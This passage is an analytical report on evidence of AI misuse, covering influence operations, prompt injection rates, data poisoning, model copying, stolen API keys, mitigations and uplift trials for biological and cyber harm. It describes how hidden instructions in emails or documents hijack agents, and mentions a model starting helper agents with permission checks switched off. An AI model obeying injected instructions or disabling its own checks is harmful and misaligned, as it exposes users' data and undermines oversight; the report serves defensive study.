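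Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and the operations with the widest reach relied on existing broadcasters. The operation at step four broadcast pro-Russian stories through a radio station in the Central African Republic. In the case without a rating, people working for Russian state media used Claude to produce material for outlets that already had audiences.

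Opinion manipulation was the most common goal in the 2023 and 2024 press reports, but a fake that journalists write about may have persuaded hardly anyone. However, Anthropic stopped some of the nine operations in its report before they could build an audience, and the report presumably misses the best-hidden ones. The low ratings are therefore good evidence that mass-produced political content often fails, but weaker evidence that it always will.

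### What one company cannot see

People who misuse AI often use more than one company's models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, a different company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Three companies could each report that operation, and adding up their reports would count the same fraud three times.

Safeguards make the records harder to interpret. In one of the biological cases, a platform serving virologists automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. From Anthropic's side, this looks like less misuse. A fall in one company's count could therefore mean people have given up or moved to another model.

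Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its investigators catch people, and in persuading governments that access to its best models needs controls. It does include embarrassing details. In one case involving a Chinese security bureau, Anthropic says Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Such admissions make the individual cases more believable, but readers still do not know how many other cases the company found and left out.

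### Google's reports

Google has a wider view than Anthropic in one respect. It owns Mandiant, a company that organisations call in after a break-in, so it can learn about attacks whichever AI model the attacker used. CyberInsider reports that Google's findings for the third quarter of 2026 drew on Mandiant's investigations, its own tracking of hacking groups and activity detected on its platforms. According to those findings, one criminal took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. SecurityWeek reports that Google also found state-backed groups trying to build AI agents for attacks, including a Chinese group experimenting with automated break-ins.

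Google publishes its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* regularly, which should make it useful for following changes over time. The November 2025 edition described a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers had begun to deploy malware that used AI while it ran. The May 2026 edition described a move towards using AI models on an industrial scale. The November 2026 edition, titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", described attackers moving beyond simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

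The direction is consistent and fits what Anthropic found, but descriptions of a new phase, an industrial scale and a threshold, all within about a year, don't establish a rate of increase. Google also sells protection against these attacks, and its announcement of the November findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes a Google security product alongside the report. This commercial interest is a reason to give the described cases more weight than the headlines, though it doesn't make the findings false.

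### What the UK's cyber agency saw

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on cyber attacks and helps them respond. It doesn't sell an AI model, so its statements are a useful check on the companies that do. The NCSC's statements changed noticeably during the autumn of 2026.

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted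 attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The last two statements may be compatible, even though the rise had supposedly been under way for two months when the agency's chief spoke of it as a future danger. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total number stays about the same, if attackers adopt AI for what they were already doing. Victims also take time to discover and report a break-in, so in early November the agency may not yet have known what had happened in October.

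The November statement is probably the best public evidence that AI-assisted attacks increased in 2026. It describes the increase only as "marked", which could mean a rise of a third or a tenfold rise. Part of the reported increase may come from better recognition. The NCSC named an attack tool that was receiving attention, and organisations that know what to look for will attribute more of their incidents to AI.

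Martin quotes the agency as saying that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Anthropic's emphasis on lone operators doing the work of teams is compatible with this but sounds more alarming.

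### Fraud and sexual imagery

Fraud and fake sexual images mainly harm individuals, and records from AI companies and cyber agencies are a poor guide to these harms. Police forces, regulators and child-protection organisations are better placed to record them because victims and the public can report to them directly, although their totals also have problems.

Many victims never report anything. People who have lost money to a fake romance may be too ashamed to tell their families, let alone the police. Others don't know there is anything to report. The 25,000 people on the dating apps could not tell the AI personas from the real people in the same feed, and the studio's software tracked which users were becoming suspicious. A victim who did complain would probably have described an expensive and disappointing dating app, so the complaint would not have been counted as AI-enabled fraud.

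Sexual imagery accounts for 31 of the 249 entries in the press study, 22 involving adults and nine involving children. Half of the adult entries were attempts to make money, nearly all by selling explicit videos of celebrities or charging customers to "undress" people in photographs. Marchal and colleagues found that everyone depicted in the harassment cases was female. Celebrities and journalists were common targets, but a celebrity's case is much more likely than a private person's to reach a newspaper, and someone whose face appears in a fake sexual picture may not know that it exists.

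Complaint totals are therefore best treated as minimum figures for the category they cover, and trends in them are best read with caution. If a police force adds a box marked "AI" to its fraud form, recorded AI fraud will jump that year even if actual AI fraud does not. Publicity about fake nude images in schools could likewise lead more pupils to come forward, which would be good but would make the problem appear to be getting worse.

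### The same case in several records

These sources are less independent than they seem. Some of the results from the 832 accounts also appear in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, because Anthropic worked with Verizon to include them. A reader of both might think two organisations had separately found the same thing.

Press coverage of company reports creates the same problem, and sometimes makes the story more dramatic. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* concentrates on the break-ins and the copying of models, and leaves out the dating apps. It describes a group searching for software flaws as "two Chinese undergraduates", though it later says that undergraduates were only part of the operation. In Anthropic's account, the two undergraduates belonged to a larger group, and one had already interned at a security company. The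 article also includes the warning that the cases are not typical. A researcher who collected media reports as Marchal and colleagues did could easily record the more dramatic version and count it as further evidence.

### Which comparisons over time are valid?

We can learn almost nothing about trends in the frequency of misuse by comparing the 2023–24 press study with the 2026 company reports. Cyberattacks made up about 1 percent of the entries in the press study, while all 832 accounts in Anthropic's study involved malicious cyber activity. Almost all of that difference comes from who collected the records and what they were looking for.

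Comparing case counts across successive Anthropic reports isn't much more reliable. The September 2026 report lists conventional weapons as a new category since November 2025. Weapons developers may have started using Claude during those months, or Anthropic may have started to notice them.

The two halves of the study of banned accounts are more comparable, because one company used the same scoring method throughout. They support the claim that the accounts Anthropic caught and could describe became riskier. The NCSC's statements are evidence that AI-assisted attacks in Britain increased during the autumn of 2026, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

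A single case can still show that something is possible. If an activist working alone got into 14 organisations, one person can do that with the AI models available in 2026, however rare such people are. It is harder to show that nobody could have done it in 2023, because a lack of press reports is weak evidence that something didn't happen.

Companies could make much better comparisons with the data they already hold. Anthropic could take random samples of accounts from 2025 and 2026, run the same detection system over both, and report the number of malicious accounts per million users. This would remove much of the uncertainty from improved detection and user growth, but it would still miss users who had moved to other models. To include them, companies would have to pool their records. Marchal and colleagues suggest a model from aviation, where a shared system collects and analyses anonymous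 safety information.

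## How are AI systems themselves attacked?

Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems, excluding research demonstrations, in press reports up to March 2024. They warned that the real number could be higher because such attacks often get little publicity. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that criminals stole its customers' access to Claude and used it to attack other organisations. It also accused seven China-based laboratories of copying its models. The largest campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

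Comparing a press study with a company's own report doesn't give a growth rate, but attackers clearly have more to steal now, because many AI systems hold passwords, read private messages and act for their users.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection works because a language model reads its instructions and the data it is given in the same stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, December 2025) compares it with an old attack on databases, in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a box meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command.

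David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that this solution isn't available for current language models. They only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and one CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it, the model has no built-in way to separate the recruiter's instruction from the one in the CV.

Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritise the operator's instructions, or by marking which parts of the text are data. Blocking known phrases is less effective because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. More training examples don't always help. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

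Users can also get past a model's own safeguards, because training makes refusals likely without guaranteeing them.

### How often does prompt injection succeed?

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people in the competition made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

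These percentages depend heavily on what the tester counts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks. Together, the two sources give six different figures for the same model:

| What the testers counted | Success against Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
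| One very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Ten very strong attempts | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios beaten at least once | 35.1% |
| 100 very strong attempts | 63% |

In that test, repeating very strong attempts raised an attacker's chance of success from 4.7 percent on a single attempt to 63 percent within 100. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, the figure would have been 99 percent, so some tasks were probably much harder to subvert than others.

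A 2025 competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) produced success rates near 100 percent. These are not rates per attempt, so they don't contradict the findings of Dziemian and colleagues. A 3 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a 95 percent chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, though unevenly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives benchmark results from July 2026 in which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of single attempts and 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 and 20.0 percent, and a less robust version of GPT-5.6 failed 43.9 percent of the time within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 described that model as the company's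 most robust yet on the same benchmark.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. Even with them, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1 percent of the time.

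Anthropic has since reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. This is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2 percent. Real attackers also look for weaknesses the testers missed.

### From tests to deployed agents

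Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because their contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. An outsider who emails a stranger's assistant usually has neither advantage.

However, attackers can test their attacks before using them. Anthropic's system card gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. If an attacker sent that email to a thousand inboxes, about two agents would obey at Opus 5's average attack success rate of 0.2 percent. But a careful attacker would try many emails on their own agent and send only one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. If the success rate were similar in real inboxes, the email could compromise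 hundreds of agents.

The evidence from agents in actual use is more limited. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 production agents, of which only 11 percent withstood a single hostile document. The assessor is little known, so this figure deserves less weight than the competition results. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, all by exploiting the same flaw.

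Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were also developing tools aimed at agents. SmarterArticles' blog post *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point, which found that detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1 percent of the prompts it observed. Detections include failed attempts, so they don't show how many agents followed the injected instructions.

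### Can anyone eliminate it?

David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. He advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop it. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder. Schneier goes further and says prevention is impossible in the general case, though he accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

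"Impossible" may be too strong, because David C's argument is about current language models, and a future design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart from the start. For systems on sale now, though, he seems right that organisations should expect some attacks to succeed. If they cannot tolerate that, a language model may be unsuitable.

The harm a prompt injection can cause depends on the system's capabilities. If a chatbot with no tools obeys a hidden instruction, its user gets a bad answer, but an agent with access to a mailbox can send the contents to a stranger. David C recommends assuming that a successful injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

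### Altered training data

Data poisoning works because developers train models on material that outsiders can change. Marchal and colleagues point out that most generative models learn from public text, images and video, much of it copied from the web. Someone who alters enough of that material may make the model worse, or teach it to respond wrongly to particular inputs.

A poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it, and users never see the data that caused the problem. But the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the altered data and train on it, which may never happen. Of the four poisoning cases in Marchal and colleagues' data, three were research and the fourth was Nightshade, a tool for artists.

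Agents that keep notes or settings between sessions give attackers a quicker way to achieve a lasting effect. One of the four July attacks that Constantin reports used poisoned memory. SmarterArticles describes attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust every time they start. These attacks don't change the model, so an operator who finds the bad file can remove it without retraining.

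### Copying a model through its answers

Extraction works because a model's answers reveal what it has learned. They sometimes include pieces of the training data, as researchers have demonstrated with ChatGPT. They also show how the model solves problems, so someone can copy it through distillation without seeing its parameters (the numbers that store what it learned).

Copying has grown since Anthropic first made accusations in February 2026, when it counted 16 million exchanges by three laboratories. Besides Alibaba's 151 million, it attributes over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. These are Anthropic's own attributions, and exchanges vary in length, so the totals only roughly indicate how much the laboratories learned.

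The copiers particularly wanted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says one laboratory tested over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract it. Most failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on those that worked. Another laboratory, Zhipu, gave up on Anthropic's better-protected Fable model and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker.

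### Stolen keys

Criminals can steal access to an AI system without exploiting any weakness in the model. An API key is a long password that lets a program use an AI service, and the key's owner is billed for the use. Companies sometimes leave keys in public code or mobile apps by mistake, and criminals search for them systematically. Other criminals set up fake discount services. One group sold cheap "Claude" access but supplied a different model, and its software stole customers' real Claude logins.

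Anthropic says that a stolen key gives thieves "loot", "compute" and "cover" at once, because they can sell it, run their own work at the owner's expense, and make that work look like the owner's. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks of further attacks, including one that compromised a French retail chain. An activist who got into 14 organisations relied entirely on stolen keys for a month.

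Attackers can also steal keys through prompt injection. A Russian-speaking criminal placed malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated testing, tricking it into revealing keys for several AI companies' services. The same person then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days in an unsuccessful attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the thieves took keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

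### Limiting the damage

The injection used in the theft from the testing system would have gained the attacker very little if that system had held only a temporary key with a small spending limit. Giving an agent access only to what its current task needs is an old security rule, and it limits the damage even when nobody detects the attack.

David C passes on a simple rule that when a language model reads something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to those of that outsider. A company wouldn't let a stranger search its files, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search them either. The drawback is that the agent can't answer a customer's question from those files on its own.

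Separating tasks can recover some of this usefulness. For example, one model could read incoming emails and pass on only a proposed date and time, while a second program with access to the calendar books the meeting. A malicious email might still cause a wrong booking, but it couldn't make the second program send out the calendar. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text separate from decisions about what an agent does next.

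Ordinary software outside the model needs to enforce these limits, because a limit that an agent can switch off offers little protection once an attacker is directing the agent. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off. No attacker was involved, and these and related problems occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs.

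A person can approve each action that is costly or hard to undo, such as paying an invoice or deleting records. SmarterArticles describes how approval failed in a 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, in which a malicious add-on hijacked a messaging tool that the user had already approved, so the assistant could send out private conversations without asking again. Approving a tool once is therefore much weaker protection than approving a particular message to a particular recipient. The approver should also see the action itself, because a hijacked agent may describe it falsely.

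Monitoring can catch some of the remaining attacks. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### Who bears the loss?

When others illicitly copy a model, its developer bears much of the commercial loss and so has a strong reason to pay for protection. Anthropic, for example, has built detection systems, introduced identity checks and changed how Claude displays its reasoning.

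Copying a model also harms people other than the company that built it, and the company has less reason to spend money protecting them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. Some requests contained working passwords, including some for a Russian government database. Those customers could not have known where their data was going. The public also bears some risk if a copied model lacks the original's safeguards.

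A stolen key costs its owner money and may bring suspicion on them, so they have good reason to guard it. But the French retailer suffered from the theft of someone else's key. That damage doesn't add to the owner's incentive to protect the key unless a court, contract or regulator makes the owner pay for it.

Prompt injection separates control over the risk from the resulting loss even more awkwardly. The AI company determines how well the model resists, the application's developer usually decides what the agent can access, and the user loses the data. People who wrote to that user may lose theirs too. Published attack success rates help businesses choose between models. A business can see that attacks succeed ten times as often on one model as on another and pay more for the safer one, but the people who write to that business can't choose which model it uses.

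## How much harm does AI add to what people could already do?

Records of misuse show that criminals use AI, but rarely show what the same criminals would have done without it. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a scam letter could have written one, copied one or paid someone for one. If the fraudster would have sent a letter anyway and fooled the same people, the chatbot added nothing to the harm, however bad the fraud was.

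Researchers measure uplift, or how much AI improves people's performance of a harmful task, by comparing people who have AI with similar people who have only search engines and other ordinary tools. Marginal risk, the extra risk AI creates for society as a whole, depends on uplift and on how many people want to do the task, what else stands in their way and how well others can defend against it. Suppose a fraud takes ten hours, with one spent writing messages and nine spent moving the money without getting caught. A chatbot that writes the messages instantly gives large uplift on the writing but saves only a tenth of the fraudster's total time.

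Ratios can mislead because they leave out the baseline risk. If AI raised an attack's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 (again, invented numbers), the uplift would be fourfold, but only three more attempts in every 10,000 would succeed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A small absolute increase can still matter if the attack is severe. If a successful attack would kill a million people, this increase would add 300 expected deaths per attempt.

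### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to make these comparisons. They were writing about open models, whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download, so the developer cannot withdraw the model or watch how people use it. Their method suits other AI systems too. It has six steps:

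1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk beyond this.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

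Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, one of which was fake sexual images. People were making these long before the current models, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them. But open image models let users make pictures of a specific person, and once somebody has adapted a model for this, people with no technical skill can use it. The models run on ordinary laptops and phones, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and the defences poor, although platforms could still act against the adapted models and the images.

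Their other case was the automated search for flaws in software. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in doing it with open models. They said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. That assumption looks much weaker after Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. The sixth step is useful here because it lets a reader see which part of the analysis has aged.

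When the authors applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six of them incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this doesn't make them wrong. Many companies' own analyses may be incomplete too. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which is roughly the first step.

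The framework covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. It also does not weigh a model's benefits against the harm, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release the model. Its authors acknowledge these limits.

### Trials with novices in biology

Biology has attracted several careful trials because a successful attack could kill very many people. Four published in 2026 are especially useful. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) tested novices on questions and computer-based problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) put novices in a real laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues) asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks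 on paper. The fourth trial appears in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, which accompanied the release of the open model Beam.

| Trial | People and task | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, eight sets of biology tasks on a computer | Internet without AI | 4.16 times more accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet without AI | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it finished the core tasks |
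| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, attack plans on paper | Internet search | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices, a plan on paper for reconstructing a virus | A different AI model | Median score of zero in both groups |

In the first trial, ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had studied science and could program, were assigned to work either with or without AI on longer problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. The true improvement is plausibly between 2.6-fold and 6.9-fold, and even the low end would be a large effect.

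Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't mean that the novices understood the subject as well as experts do. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices seem not to have got as much out of the models as they could have.

The laboratory trial is the most informative about whether such knowledge turns into practical ability. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants received objectives but no instructions. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

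Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Nine successes are too few to show that AI doesn't help. The result is compatible with AI making people anywhere from less than a third to more than twice as likely to succeed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. They later calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

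The partial results suggest some uplift. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. It is still decent evidence that these models did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed.

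It is unclear how this would carry over to a real attacker. The participants had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions, and someone with a year might turn faster early progress into a finished product. But the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and did separate, partly simplified tasks. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and make all the stages work together.

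### What counts as material uplift?

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested a model before its release. Some participants planned an attack from scratch with AI, some planned without it, and others first planned without it and then revised their plans with AI on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had influenced.

The team called uplift material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revised ones. If a model greatly helped people to write a plan but did little for those who already had one, the uplift would not count as material. The finding of "no material uplift" in three of the four fields therefore doesn't rule out some uplift. But the team made many comparisons, and a looser rule would probably have flagged some differences that arose by chance.

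The same trial shows why the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated the instruction in 69 percent of the AI-assisted chemical plans as equal to an expert's or better, yet AI produced no material uplift in chemistry over an ordinary internet search. A company that tested only the model's answers would have been much more alarmed than one that compared AI with internet search.

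For radiological weapons, the uplift did exceed the threshold. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and reports that the altered model no longer exceeded the threshold when the team retested it. All of these scores are expert guesses about whether written plans would have worked, because nobody could ethically try them out.

Reflection AI's trial tested a narrower question because it had no group working without AI. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85 percent of that group's total.

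Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial could not measure uplift directly because it had no group without AI, but the conclusion has some basis. Most participants scored zero, the lowest possible score, so AI cannot have improved on what they would have managed without it. The person who scored 56 is a reason for caution, because a catastrophe needs only one capable attacker. For this kind of harm, exceptional users matter more than the median user. With ten people per group, we can't tell whether Kimi K3 helped that person or whether they would have done well with almost anything.

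### Why the results differ

Neither newer models nor safeguards explain why AI had a large effect on written tasks but a small, uncertain one in the laboratory. The two trials used overlapping sets of models from about the same period. Hong and colleagues had the models' safety classifiers switched off and still found less uplift, while nearly 90 percent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

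The most likely explanation is the nature of the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A chatbot's explanation of a technique doesn't give someone steady hands or a feel for when cells look unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

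Skill at using AI probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. In the laboratory, participants who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, which suggests that asking more questions doesn't help much on its own. Hong and colleagues think novices may struggle to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next.

Trials that include only novices can't measure how much AI helps trained people. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training, arguing that they could already plan an attack and that safety policies mostly concern people whom AI would newly enable. This is sensible if the worry is that AI will increase the number of attackers. But a trained biologist can tell good advice from bad and has the practical skills that the novices lacked, so AI might help such a person more. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each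 may be much closer to success.

The physical barrier may also weaken. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with software. In one demonstration, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled pieces of DNA. Few people have such a robot, but it reduces the need for the manual skill whose absence seems to have held the novices back.

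### Null results for older models

A finding of no uplift applies only to the models tested. Among the earlier trials that Gupta and colleagues list, one with 15 teams and AI models from summer 2023 found no significant effect on plans for biological attacks. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most mild uplift. In 2025, Anthropic reported 2.53-fold uplift with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with the smaller Sonnet 4, based on groups of only eight to ten people.

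These trials used different tasks and scoring, and some were tiny, so they don't give a growth rate. They do show that it would have been a mistake to treat the reassuring results for 2023 models as permanent. It would also be a mistake to treat Hong and colleagues' laboratory result that way, because the models they tested date from mid-2025 and have since been replaced several times. Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

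Changes to an existing model can also make a result out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made on the day of release does not establish how much harm an open model could do later, because users can retrain it in ways that weaken its safeguards. Testing an open model with its safeguards switched off is therefore usually the better guide to what a determined attacker could get from it. When people can reach a model only through the company's own service, it makes sense to measure uplift with and without safeguards, since the difference shows what the safeguards achieve.

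### Cyberattack, fraud and persuasion

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) breaks a cyberattack into stages and examines what AI adds to each, then does the same for defence. Its judgements of what AI can do date from April 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful. If AI makes it ten times faster to find a way into a network, but attackers spend most of their time working out what to do once inside, the number of successful attacks may not change much. Defenders could even end up better off if they find and fix the same flaws first.

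The observed operations cannot replace a controlled comparison. We know that the activist got into 14 organisations with AI's help, but not how many they would have got into without it. A trial could give people of equal skill the same practice network, with and without AI, and record how many got in and how long they took. It should include experienced attackers as well as beginners, because experienced attackers carry out many of the serious break-ins.

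For fraud, the number of victims per fraudster is a better measure than the persuasiveness of each message, because much of what AI offers fraudsters is volume. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 messages a day and deceives one recipient in 50. With AI, the same person sends 2,000 messages a day and deceives one in 200. In a trial that compared individual messages, the AI versions would be only a quarter as effective, but the fraudster would go from two victims every five days to ten every day. Existing defences could prevent some of this increase. Kapoor and colleagues point out that spam filters can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it.

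Bengio and colleagues say that scams and other criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Without such data, it is hard to complete even the second of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, establishing how much harm happens anyway.

For political persuasion, Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. That could still considerably help a campaign that would otherwise have had to hire writers. But people in an experiment read what researchers give them, whereas a campaign has to find an audience first. Most of the AI-assisted influence operations that Anthropic described in 2026 drew little genuine engagement. If reaching readers is the hard part, cheaper and better text adds less harm than the experiments suggest.

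### Which baseline?

All of these comparisons need a baseline. The obvious one is an internet without AI, but that is disappearing, and researchers already have to construct it. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that now appear in search engines, and Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to use a search page without them.

Companies increasingly use a different baseline, the models other companies have already released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks did this in some form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company using this baseline might relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

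A company can reasonably argue for relaxing its safeguards when anyone can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, because strict safeguards then inconvenience its customers and stop very few attackers. OpenAI said it would relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep them more protective than the rival's. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also push for regulation to reduce the total risk.

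Small increases in risk add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* argues that if developers compare each model with the riskiest ones already available, every release can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of success without AI, and companies ignore any increase smaller than one percentage point. If ten models come out in turn and each adds half a point, companies will ignore every increase, even though the chance of success has risen to 6 percent.

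In Reflection AI's report, the open model Beam scored 61 percent on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models and about twice the reference score for human experts. The other 12 models also beat the experts, and the best four of them were within a point of Beam. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its framework means that the model adds nothing material compared with similar open models. That may well be true, and the uplift trial and other tests support it. But the same reasoning could clear each of the 13 models in turn, without showing whether the world is safe with all of them available.

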